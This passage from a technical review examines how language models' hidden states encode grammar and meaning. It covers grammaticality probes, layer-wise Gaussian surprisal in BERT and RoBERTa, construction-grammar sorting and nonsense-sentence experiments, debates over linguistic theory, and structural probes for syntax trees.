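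Most of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference. Li and Kim tested the probe by labeling sentences with a fixed threshold, but tested probabilities by comparing them within pairs, which is an easier task. They also compared the probe's scores within pairs, across 25 models from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. On that test, the probe ranged from 13 points worse than probabilities to 7 points better, and generally did better relative to probabilities in larger models. Wang and colleagues tested only models with at least one billion parameters, the range where probes do relatively well.

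The remaining differences also favour the earlier study:

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Weights adjusted to separate the two groups | Difference between two averages |
| Training sentences | About 50,000 originals, plus damaged copies | 1,600, from linguistics publications |
| Layer | The best one for each model | Always the last |
| Scoring of the probe | Comparison between sentences | Fixed threshold, and comparison within pairs |

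Li and Kim attribute their lower accuracy to the simpler classifier and the fixed choice of layer. They wanted to measure how much information is easy to extract, not to get the highest possible score. The two studies therefore agree that larger models' hidden states contain information about grammar that their probabilities don't fully reflect.

Li and Kim provide better evidence that this information concerns grammar. In one experiment, they trained the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that only detected improbable sentences should have failed, but accuracy fell by at most about 3 points in any model. Probes trained on one type of error also often detected others. Li and Kim then tested probes trained on English on other languages in five models. The probes worked nearly as well on those languages in the Llama models, but much less well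 in one OLMo and one Qwen model.

Neither study changed the hidden states to see whether the model's predictions changed with them. The hidden states contain the information, but it is unclear how much of it the model uses when it produces text. The comparison with probabilities is also somewhat uneven, since the probe learns from thousands of labelled examples which parts of the hidden state matter for grammar, and a probability comparison involves no such training.

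### One model, six scores

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B appears in the studies by Chen and Jumelet and by Wang and colleagues. Guessing would give 50% on every row:

| Test sentences | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP, 101 languages | Asking which sentence is correct | 55% |
| MultiBLiMP, 101 languages | Probabilities, within pairs | 81% |
| BLiMP, English | Probabilities, any two sentences | 60% |
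| BLiMP, English | Probabilities, within pairs | 78% |
| BLiMP, English | Probe, any two sentences | 76% |
| BLiMP, English | Probe, within pairs | 84% |

Someone who reported only the top row would conclude that the model barely knows any grammar, yet the bottom row puts the same model within five points of the average person on BLiMP. Each score is useful for a different purpose. Asking the model is the right test for someone who wants a chatbot to correct their grammar, and the poor result matters to that person whatever the hidden states contain. Someone claiming that the model never learned a rule from its training text needs evidence from at least the probabilities, and preferably a probe as well.

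This complicates Li's view of probing as a way to find a model's weaknesses, because a weakness on one measure may not appear on another. Outsiders who can only prompt a commercial model often can't tell whether a wrong answer about a sentence means the model lacks the rule or only failed to apply it to the question.

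## Where in the network anomalous sentences register

A low probability shows that a word is unexpected, but not what is wrong with it. In sentences like "The cats won't ___ the food that Mary gives them", RoBERTa reliably gives "eat" a higher probability than "eating" or "bake". "Eating" is a grammatical error, while "bake" is grammatical but makes no sense with cats as the subject. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models' inner layers respond differently to the two kinds of error.

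### Three kinds of anomaly

In 1957 Chomsky contrasted "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical nonsense, with "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which isn't even grammatical. Early brain studies seemed to find a similar division. Words that made no sense in context produced an N400, while grammatical errors produced a positive response about 600 milliseconds after the word, known as the P600. Li and colleagues looked for a comparable division between a model's layers, using three types of anomaly:

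- A **morphosyntactic anomaly** is a word in the wrong form, as in "the boy eat the sandwich". Changing the form of that word corrects the sentence.
- A **semantic anomaly** breaks a verb's selectional restrictions, which are its requirements for its subject or object. "The house eats the sandwich" is an example, because the subject of "eat" should be alive.
- A **commonsense anomaly** describes something implausible in an otherwise acceptable sentence, such as "the customer served the waitress".

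Linguists don't agree on where ungrammaticality ends and semantic anomaly begins, so these definitions are deliberately narrow. Li and colleagues assembled 12 sets of sentence pairs, with one ordinary and one anomalous sentence in each pair. Three sets came from BLiMP and had 2,000 pairs each. The other nine came from seven experiments on people, had 30 to 120 pairs each, and included the commonsense and role-reversal sentences that Ettinger had used.

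### Scoring a hidden state

Language models compute word probabilities only at the final layer, so Li and colleagues needed another measure for the layers below it. They measured how far a hidden state departs from those that ordinary text produces:

1. Run 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus through the model and save the hidden state of every word at one layer.
2. Calculate the average of these vectors, **μ**, and their covariance matrix, **Σ**, which records how much each number in the vectors varies and which numbers vary together. These define a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve.
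3. Run a test sentence through the model and score each word's hidden state **y** by the negative logarithm of its probability density: G = −log p(**y** | **μ**, **Σ**).
4. Add up the scores of all the words in the sentence.
5. Repeat the procedure for every layer.

Li and colleagues call this score surprisal, but it differs from the surprisal of a word because the Gaussian model doesn't predict words. It measures only how unusual a vector is. For vectors with D numbers (768 in this study), the score is

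G = ½d² + ½(D log 2π + log |**Σ**|), where d² = (**y** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**y** − **μ**)

Only d, the Mahalanobis distance, depends on the word. It is the distance from the average, adjusted for how ordinary vectors vary.

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the two had a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rose and fell together. Then d² = (y₁² − 1.6y₁y₂ + y₂²) / 0.36, which gives these scores:

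| Hidden state | Ordinary distance from the average | d² | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10 | 6.3 |

All three vectors are equally far from the average, but (1, −1) gets a much higher score because its numbers have opposite signs, which is rare in this imaginary text. When Li and colleagues ignored such correlations, RoBERTa's accuracy on BLiMP fell from 83% to about 75%.

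The 83% accuracy is impressive for a method trained without ungrammatical sentences or labels. The Gaussian model can't learn from labels how to detect errors, as a probing classifier might. Training it on more than 1,000 sentences improved accuracy little. The best layer was the 9th of 12 in BERT, the 11th in RoBERTa and the 6th in XLNet, a 2019 model that learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders. Accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer in all three, probably because that layer is specialised for predicting words.

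In the lower layers, the score largely reflects word frequency. Common words have hidden states near the average and rare words have hidden states far from it, whether or not they fit the sentence. This effect weakens in higher layers.

To compare layers and test sets, Li and colleagues defined the surprisal gap. For each pair, they subtracted the ordinary sentence's score from the anomalous sentence's score, and then divided the mean of these differences by their standard deviation:

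surprisal gap = mean(difference) / SD(difference)

If the differences in four pairs are 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the gap is 2.8. If they are −12, 20, −8 and 16, the mean is still 4, but the standard deviation is 14.1 and the gap is only 0.28. A gap near zero means the anomalous sentences don't consistently score higher.

### What RoBERTa's output did not show

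In RoBERTa, grammatical errors produced a clear gap from layer 3 or 4, while most semantic anomalies did so only from about layer 9. For commonsense anomalies, the gap stayed near zero at every layer.

Li and colleagues also compared the Gaussian model's accuracy at layer 11 with the accuracy of RoBERTa's output. To measure the latter, they hid the critical word and compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave the two candidates. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They left out about 30% of the pairs because a critical word was missing from one of the models' vocabularies.

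| Type | Ordinary / anomalous | Gaussian model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 97% | 96% |
| | Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 98% | almost 100% |
| | The cats won't eat / eating the food | 100% | 100% |
| Semantic | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | 77% | 75% |
| | The pilot flew / amazed the airplane | 93% | 96% |
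| | Corey's hamster explored / entertained a backpack | 94% | 100% |
| | The cats won't eat / bake the food | 84% | 100% |
| | The plane landed / laughed on the runway | 91% | 98% |
| Commonsense | Corey's hamster explored / lifted a backpack | 75% | 45% |
| | (After "Checkmate") She was good at chess / monopoly | 58% | 88% |
| | Which customer the waitress / which waitress the customer had served | 43% | not measured |
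| | Prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs | 49% | 94% |

The two sets of cat sentences make the cleanest comparison because both anomalies replace the same word in the same sentence. RoBERTa's layers show a difference between the two sets, but an output score would not, because the model's output was right every time on both.

Output scores also didn't reveal a difference between BERT's and RoBERTa's hidden states. On the runway sentences, BERT's output was right 100% of the time and RoBERTa's 98%. The Gaussian model scored 91% with RoBERTa's hidden states but only 53% with BERT's, which is no better than guessing. In BERT, only grammatical errors produced a clear surprisal gap.

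XLNet also showed a gap only for grammatical errors, but on the casserole sentences its output was right just 58% of the time, compared with 83% for the Gaussian model. XLNet was not originally trained with words hidden behind a special marker, so this way of testing its output may suit it badly. That wouldn't explain why its hidden states lack RoBERTa's pattern for semantic anomalies. Li and colleagues suggest that architecture and the amount of training data both matter, but they do not explain the difference.

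### Grammar before meaning?

One set of semantically anomalous sentences, such as "The pilot amazed the airplane," doesn't fit the pattern because it produced a gap in RoBERTa's early layers, much as grammatical errors did. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the real division may not be between syntax and semantics. Word frequency could also produce an early gap if the anomalous verbs were rarer, although experimenters usually control for this.

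Word frequency might affect the main result too. A grammatical pair contains two forms of the same word, such as "disgust" and "disgusts", whereas a semantic pair contains two unrelated words. Frequency differences between unrelated words would make the lower layers' scores noisier, and the surprisal gap shrinks as noise increases. Some semantic anomalies might therefore seem to register in later layers than they do.

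The comparison with the brain is even weaker. Later experiments found exceptions to the early account, and researchers no longer think the N400 corresponds to any simple division such as syntax versus semantics. Even on the early account, the brain responded to semantic anomalies first, which is the reverse of RoBERTa's order.

Better evidence supports a looser connection between depth and timing. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) compared people's responses with word surprisal calculated from a model's inner layers. According to the summary in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), shallower layers better predicted fast measures, such as how long readers look at a word, while deeper layers better predicted slower ones, including the N400. This result relates depth to how quickly a response occurs, whatever kind of anomaly causes it.

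### Why implausible events seemed to leave no trace

RoBERTa's output was right on 94% of pairs like "Prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs", while the Gaussian model was at chance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the output score covers one hidden word, while the Gaussian score is a sum over every word in the visible sentence. Still, RoBERTa must encode some information about whom prosecutors usually accuse for its output to be this accurate.

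The Gaussian model can miss information of this kind. In the two-number example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) get the same score, although a classifier could tell them apart. If plausible and implausible sentences differed in this way, the model would score both as ordinary text. So the finding that commonsense anomalies don't register at any layer means only that they don't make hidden states unusual.

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the information directly in models' hidden states. Their sentences described probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". For each pair of categories, they subtracted one average hidden state from the other to get a direction, as Li and Kim later did for grammar, and compared the sentences in new pairs along it. In models with at least two billion parameters,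 this distinguished the categories at least as well as comparing sentence probabilities did, even on sentences from other experiments.

Lepori and colleagues used these directions in Gemma 2 9B to predict what percentage of people would call an event possible. For cleaning a cloud, the prediction was 9%, close to the 5% of participants who called it possible. A prediction based on sentence probability was 57%. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that changing hidden states along these directions changes the text a model produces, which suggests that the model uses this information.

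Inconceivable events, which break selectional restrictions, became distinguishable in the earliest layers, and the difference between improbable and impossible events emerged last. This extends the order found in RoBERTa and shows that larger models represent plausibility internally. It doesn't settle whether RoBERTa does too, because the base version has far fewer than two billion parameters and the method worked less well on small models.

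On the hamster sentences, however, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all did no better than chance at choosing "explored" over "lifted", scoring between 45% and 60%. The choice was probably difficult because the original experimenters had picked sentences in which neither verb is expected. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found a similar weakness in a wider test, where models often failed to give possible but atypical events a higher probability than impossible ones. They did worse than chance when the impossible word suited the topic and the possible one did not.

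RoBERTa's hidden states did better than its output on the hamster sentences. The Gaussian model was right on 75% of them, a partial exception to the claim that commonsense anomalies register nowhere. But the evidence is thin, because the percentages imply that only 20 pairs remained after the exclusions. Guessing would do at least this well about 2% of the time.

### From BERT's layers to larger models

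The idea that models process grammar before meaning predates this study. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probing classifiers on the 24-layer version of BERT for eight tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or deciding whether two expressions refer to the same person. They gave each classifier more and more layers and recorded how much each new one improved its score. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the average layer at which the classifier solves an example is roughly

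expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

For instance, if three layers add 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1) / 10 = 1.5.

Across the network's layers, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the network. The order held on average but not for every sentence. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers at first labelled Toronto as a city. They changed the label to a sports team only after identifying Toronto as the thing that someone "smoked".

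Tenney and colleagues used labelled examples and ordinary sentences, while Li and colleagues used anomalies and no labels in training, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* found the same order in six Llama and Qwen models. Classifiers reached 95% of their best score at an earlier layer for grammatical errors than for conceptual ones, such as "A cup adds air to a mixture", where "cup" replaces "whisk".

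The pattern is less clear-cut in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, because syntactic information doesn't fade when meaning emerges after the early layers. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared sentences that share a sequence of parts of speech but not a meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also compared sentences with their paraphrases. Their similarity measure is 0 for unrelated sets of hidden states and 1 when the nearest neighbours match perfectly. For sentences with the same structure, it stayed above 0.7 throughout the network. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the end.

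The early strength of syntax may partly reflect how Acevedo and colleagues defined it, as a sequence of parts of speech. That is a shallow description of a sentence, and a word's part of speech can often be identified from the word alone. In the data that Tenney and colleagues used, a classifier got 89% of parts of speech right from BERT's word vectors before any layer had added context.

Acevedo and colleagues also tried to separate the two kinds of information. They averaged the hidden states of many sentences with the same structure to get a syntactic vector, **S**, and those of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a semantic vector, **T**. They then removed the part of a sentence's hidden state **X** that points in the direction of **S**:

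**X** − (**X**·**S** / |**S**|²) **S**

They did the same with **T** and measured the best results across all layers:

| | Classifier identifies the sentence structure | Correct paraphrase among the three closest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 85% | 85% |
| Semantic vector removed | 85% | 66% |
| Syntactic vector removed | 10% | 90% |

Removing either kind of information mainly harmed the test that depends on it, which is good evidence that the two are partly separate. The separation was less complete on the similarity measure, where removing the syntactic vector also made paraphrases less alike. The sentences had at most ten words, and Acevedo and colleagues did not test whether removing these vectors changes DeepSeek-V3's output.

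Other recent work also argues against assigning syntax and semantics to separate groups of layers. Many of the studies that report where syntactic information is strongest point to the middle layers, but *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) notes that they usually don't describe it as absent elsewhere. The grammaticality probe of Wang and colleagues also generally worked best in the middle layers, yet a probe using random neurons from across the network still did better than chance. Even information about individual words doesn't fade steadily with depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a classifier's accuracy at identifying words was highest in the earliest layers, dropped in the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end.

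## Verb constructions and the choice of linguistic theory

Calling "the house eats the sandwich" a semantic anomaly assumes that verbs place requirements on their subjects and objects. Linguists agree that they do, but disagree about how much of a sentence's meaning comes from the verb. People who read "He sneezed the napkin off the table" immediately understand that the napkin moved, although "sneeze" doesn't normally take an object or describe moving anything.

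Lexicalist theories long dominated the generative linguistics that Chomsky founded. They hold that each verb's entry in the mental dictionary specifies its argument structure, including how many arguments the verb takes (subject, objects and so on), their grammatical form, and how they relate to the verb's meaning. "Sneeze" takes only a subject, while "hit" also takes an object. To explain the napkin sentence, a lexicalist has to add another sense of "sneeze", roughly "move something by sneezing".

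Adele Goldberg and other construction grammarians find such extra senses implausible. They propose that the sentence pattern has its own meaning, which combines with the meaning of the verb. They call any pairing of form and meaning a construction, including idioms like "under the weather" and even single words. Some evidence for this view comes from an experiment with people. "Tom crutched Lyn an apple" was more likely than "Tom crutched an apple" to make them infer that someone received an apple, although "crutch" isn't normally a verb.

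Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, looked for evidence of these constructions in language models. Four of them can be illustrated with a single verb:

| Construction | Example | Meaning of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Bob cut the bread | The subject acts on the object |
| Ditransitive | Bob cut Joe the bread | The subject transfers something to someone |
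| Caused motion | Bob cut the bread into the pan | The subject makes the object move |
| Resultative | Bob cut the bread apart | The subject changes the object's state |

Both theories allow the napkin sentence, so comparing its probability with that of a similar but unacceptable sentence can't show which theory describes a model better. Li and colleagues instead examined hidden states, using two experiments that psychologists had designed for people.

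### Sorting by verb or by construction

In 2000, Bencini and Goldberg gave 17 people 16 cards, each with a sentence that combined one of four verbs with one of the four constructions. They asked the participants to sort the cards into four piles by overall meaning. "Chris threw Linda the pencil" could go with "Pat threw the keys onto the roof", which has the same verb, or with "Beth got Liz an invitation", which has the same construction. On average, the piles were closer to a sort by construction than to a sort by verb. Liang later gave the same task to Chinese learners of English. Beginners sorted more by verb, while advanced learners sorted more by construction, like native speakers.

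The version for language models works like this:

1. Pick four verbs at random from ten that fit all four constructions, and use templates to write 16 sentences.
2. Run each sentence through the model and average its hidden states at the second-to-last layer, which gives one vector per sentence.
3. Group the vectors into four clusters by repeatedly merging the closest ones.
4. Count how many sentences would have to change clusters to produce a perfect sort by construction, and do the same for verbs.
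5. Repeat this for 1,000 sets of sentences.

Each count, called a deviation, runs from 0 to 12. A perfect sort by verb has a construction deviation of 12, because each cluster contains one sentence of each construction and only four of the 16 sentences can stay where they are. If a model sorts perfectly by construction, except that it puts "Chris threw Linda the pencil" with the transitive sentences, its construction deviation is 1 and its verb deviation is 11.

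Li and colleagues tested RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words, and four smaller related models trained on between one million and one billion. Only the model trained on one million words sorted sentences more by verb than by construction. The model trained on ten million words already favored construction, and this preference grew with more training text, much as it had grown with proficiency in Liang's learners. When Li plotted the sentence vectors in two dimensions, RoBERTa's formed clear groups by construction but those of the model trained on 100 million words did not, so the preference was probably still fairly weak in the middle of the range.

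The resemblance to people is weaker in other languages. In German, Italian and Spanish, all the models grouped sentences more by construction than by verb, but people in a German experiment sorted mainly by verb, and those in a Spanish one used verbs and constructions about equally. The results for these models aren't statistically reliable because there was only one set of sentences per language. The human task isn't very stable either. Bencini and Goldberg got significantly different results from two runs that differed only in the wording of the instructions.

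A more serious problem is that sentences with the same construction also look alike. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023), which argues for wider use of construction grammar in probing, says the sentences had no words in common, so the models must have recognised a shared pattern. But that pattern could be purely grammatical, such as a name and a verb followed by another name and a noun. Acevedo and colleagues found that sentences can have similar hidden states in DeepSeek-V3 just because they share a sequence of parts of speech. The sentences also had some words in common. In the sample set that Li prints, every caused-motion sentence contains "onto" or "into", and two of the four resultatives end in "apart". A sort by construction may therefore reflect form, meaning or both.

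### Nonsense sentences

The other experiment was meant to isolate the meaning of the pattern. Johnson and Goldberg had shown people nonsense such as "He daxed her the norp", then asked them to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. People were faster when the word fitted the construction, such as "gave" in this example, than when it didn't, such as "made".

Language models don't have comparable reaction times, so Li and colleagues measured distances between hidden states. They also replaced the invented words with random real ones, because a model may respond unpredictably to words that it never saw in training. They generated 5,000 sentences for each construction, with removal in place of the transitive:

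| Construction | Example | Common verb with a similar meaning | Rarer verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | She traded her the epicenter | gave | handed |
| Resultative | He cut it seasonal | made | turned |
| Caused motion | He registered it on the diamond | put | placed |
| Removal | He declined it from her | took | removed |

For "She traded her the epicenter", they took RoBERTa's hidden state for "traded", **v**. They compared it with **p**, the average hidden state for "gave" across a large sample of ordinary British text, using the Euclidean distance:

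d(**v**, **p**) = √ Σᵢ (vᵢ − pᵢ)²

They then did the same for "made", "put" and "took". If RoBERTa associates the ditransitive pattern with giving, "traded" should be closest to "gave". It was, and in all four constructions the fitting verb was the nearest of the common verbs. Results for the rarer verbs were less consistent, but the fitting verb was always nearest or second nearest.

Several simple explanations don't account for the results. The verbs were random, so none was more likely to appear in one construction than in another. The words "on" and "from" might identify two of the constructions, but the ditransitive and resultative sentences have no such clue. A few numbers in RoBERTa's vectors might also vary so much that they dominate every distance. But when Li and colleagues rescaled each number by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the results barely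 changed.

They concede that they couldn't rule out one further explanation. A word's hidden state contains information about its neighbours and its position in the sentence as well as its meaning. By one estimate, 87% of uses of "give" are ditransitive, so the average vector for "gave" may encode "a verb followed by two noun phrases". The vector for "traded" in the nonsense sentence would be close to it for that reason alone, and RoBERTa could pass the test without representing any transfer from one person to another.

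The experiment shows that RoBERTa's hidden state for a verb depends on the pattern around it, even when the words make no sense together. Li and colleagues use this result to argue against claims that such models are largely insensitive to word order. The result is much weaker evidence that RoBERTa represents what the patterns mean.

### Testing meaning through inference

Li and colleagues suggested that a test of inference could avoid this problem, for example by asking whether a ditransitive sentence entails that someone received something. Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used this kind of test on eight constructions, including the resultative and caused motion. They took sentences with relatively unusual wording from collections of real text. One was "I brushed my hair smooth", which entails that the brushing made the hair smooth.

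They also tested lookalikes, which have the same grammatical pattern but a different meaning. "He hammered the metal flat" is a resultative, because the hammering made the metal flat. "I bought the apples fresh" is a depictive, in which the adjective describes the apples at the time of the purchase. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Original constructions (435 items) | Lookalikes (99 items) |
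|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1-preview (on a subset of the original constructions) | 90% | 46% |
| People | 90% | 83% |

GPT-4o was nearly perfect on resultatives, but it judged that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them". This answer would make sense if it had read the sentence as a resultative, in which buying the apples made them fresh. GPT-3.5 scored 26%, worse than guessing, which also suggests a systematic error. Three worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's score on the original constructions to 91%, but left its score on the lookalikes at 50%. None of those examples was a lookalike, so they may have encouraged the wrong reading.

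The human scores are less reliable than they appear, because they measure how often a second author agreed with the original labels, and the team revised the items for the original constructions until agreement reached 90%. Even so, the gap on the lookalikes is too large to dismiss. Scivetti and colleagues also call the error a failure of causal reasoning that could have catastrophic consequences in AI systems, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 99 items. All five models date from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models now.

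### Meaning comes after form

In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models by comparing probabilities instead of prompting. They used the expressions "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", which place two things on a scale, usually with the more extreme one second. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" therefore implies that lifting the tiny rock is easier.

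A model might prefer that conclusion just because it has learned that tiny rocks are easy to lift. To correct for this, the researchers replaced "let alone" with "or", which doesn't imply a scale, and compared the effect on two follow-up sentences. With invented surprisals, the calculation looks like this:

| First sentence | "Lifting a tiny rock is easier ..." | "Lifting a tiny rock is harder ..." | Difference |
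|---|---|---|---|
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one | 9 bits | 14 bits | 5 bits |
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one | 10 bits | 13 bits | 3 bits |

The model gets this item right because "let alone" increases its preference for "easier" from 3 bits to 5. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Another version uses the sentence "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", where "let alone" should make the implausible conclusion more likely.

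Most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters did no better than chance, however much text they had trained on. Above that size, most did better than chance, and a few as small as 400 million parameters scored over 90%. Even very small models did well on the form of the constructions, for example by giving a low probability to "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", which lacks the necessary negation.

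Pythia, a model with 12 billion parameters, also learned form before meaning during training. Its scores on form peaked long before its scores on meaning, and its accuracy on BLiMP levelled off before it did better than chance on meaning. Improvements in meaning tended to coincide with improvements in knowledge of physical relations (a correlation of 0.48), but that doesn't establish that one depends on the other.

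All the models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters failed the tests of meaning, but in the sorting experiment, ten million words were enough for a model to prefer sorting by construction. Frequency partly explains the difference. "Let alone" appears about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, so 100 million tokens would contain fewer than 300 examples, whereas patterns like the ditransitive are common. One would also expect this difference if sorting mainly measured form.

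Scivetti and colleagues say they found this knowledge in smaller models than earlier work had because their test was better designed. An earlier test used sentences such as "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", where nothing suggests a scale. The criticism is reasonable, but the earlier test's negative result came from a single model with 125 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens. Models of that kind also fail the new test, so the old sentences may not have caused the failure.

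### The theory behind the questions

The weaknesses a probe can find depend on the linguistic theory behind it. BLiMP's argument-structure pairs test what particular verbs allow, and GPT-2 did worse than people on them. Li and colleagues studied argument structure as a property of patterns and reported a strength. The lookalike test is also based on construction grammar. Scivetti and colleagues expected models to overextend a pattern's most entrenched meaning, the one speakers know from frequent use with a particular verb, such as "make" in resultatives.

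Li's claim that probing gives a global view of a model needs qualifying. Li does specify that the weaknesses are those visible from the perspective of linguistic theory, but linguists have several theories, which emphasize different things. *CxMP* (2026), for instance, has 43,000 pairs that test the meaning of constructions. Its resultative items test whether a model can tell who caused a change and who underwent it, which a model's score on BLiMP's verbs doesn't measure.

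Some researchers doubt that existing linguistic theory is the right standard. In 2023, Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language and are themselves theories of language. He admits that it can be hard to work out what a model is doing, "even though the theory is certainly in there". On this view, interpreting a model means extracting its theory, and there is no reason to expect that theory to match the categories linguists already use.

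Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reply in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that predicting something doesn't explain it. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' movements very accurately, even though it wrongly put the Earth at the centre. They also argue that nobody can judge whether a model's abilities match people's without a separate account of what people can do. English speakers accept "I think she loves herself" and reject "I think she loves myself". A tester could notice that the second sounds wrong, but needs a theory to say which other sentences should be wrong for the same reason.

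Their own examination of BLiMP supports this. In two-thirds of its subject-verb agreement sentences, the verb comes right after the subject. In the rest, another noun intervenes, but the subject is always the first noun. A model could therefore get every sentence right by making the verb agree with the first noun, without any knowledge of sentence structure. Noticing this flaw takes some syntactic theory, but linguists also built BLiMP, so theory alone doesn't guarantee a well-controlled test. GPT-2 doesn't seem to have followed the first-noun rule consistently, since intervening nouns lowered its score.

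Kodner and colleagues present this as a defence of generative linguistics, but the argument shows only that testers need some theory. The questions about "let alone" and the fresh apples came from construction grammar. Testers can also find some weaknesses with very little linguistic theory, as Gururangan and colleagues did with a word-counting classifier.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend a middle position against critics on both sides. They don't think language models replace linguistic theories, and they argue that anyone who wants to explain how a brain or a model handles language must use the concepts of linguistics "or else reinvent them". In their view, the alternative is to give up on explanation, as some AI researchers are inclined to do. They quote Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's suggestion that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized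 model briefly enough for people to understand.

Their case rests mainly on successful studies, including their own, that used linguistic concepts. These studies are good evidence that the concepts are useful, but showing that they are indispensable would require a comparison with methods that don't use them.

Futrell and Mahowald also don't expect to find a neat circuit for each concept. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", which is a description that explains behaviour even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. For example, most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, though they may never have thought about it, and this belief helps to predict what they will say. Similarly, the ditransitive construction could help explain RoBERTa's behaviour without being stored in any particular place.

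This is a sensible standard, but it needs safeguards, because if it is too loose, researchers could find any theory's concepts in a model. Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly powerful interpretability method can detect structure that isn't there. They see more promise in causal interventions, in which researchers change part of a network and observe the effect on its output. Li and colleagues only measured distances, so they couldn't tell whether RoBERTa uses what they found.

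The distances also don't settle the dispute between lexicalists and construction grammarians. A lexicalist could say that the context led RoBERTa to give "traded" a sense like "gave". That explanation is harder to believe for "She surged it civil", another of the nonsense sentences, because no dictionary would list a sense of "surge" that fits. But if the distances reflect grammatical form, they don't support either account of meaning. Futrell and Mahowald see the success of language models as support for theories in which people learn language from patterns of use, and construction grammar is close to this tradition. They add that models might still have learned the formal structures of generative linguistics, and that researchers should test this directly. Some researchers have begun to do so by building probes based on rival theories of syntax.

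## Syntax trees in hidden states and what they fail to predict

To look for a theory's syntax in a model, researchers first have to decide what form it would take there. Many have used dependency grammar, which links each word to the word it depends on, so that the links of a sentence form a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found that one can recover most of this tree from the distances between a sentence's hidden states. There is only weak evidence that models whose hidden states yield more accurate trees also make fewer grammatical errors.

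### From distances to a tree

The distance between two words in a syntax tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it comes right before "was". The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because words at a distance of 1 are directly linked.

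Hidden states contain much besides syntax, so the plain distance between two of them is a poor guide to the tree. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix **B** that picks out the useful part of each hidden state **h**, and measures the squared distance between the results:

d(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ)² = |**B**(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)|²

Hewitt and Manning trained **B** on sentences whose trees were already known. The training makes the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances by minimising

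Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | tree distance(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ)² |

where |s| is the number of words in sentence s. One matrix has to work for every sentence.

In the sentence "The old car stopped", "The" and "old" depend on "car", and "car" depends on "stopped". Suppose **B** reduces each word's hidden state to two numbers: (0, 0) for "car", (1, 0) for "The", (0, 1) for "old" and (−1, 0) for "stopped".

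| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| old, car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car, stopped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The, old | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| old, stopped | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The, stopped | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The sum counts each pair in both orders, so this sentence adds 2 × 2 / 16 = 0.25 to the total that training minimises.

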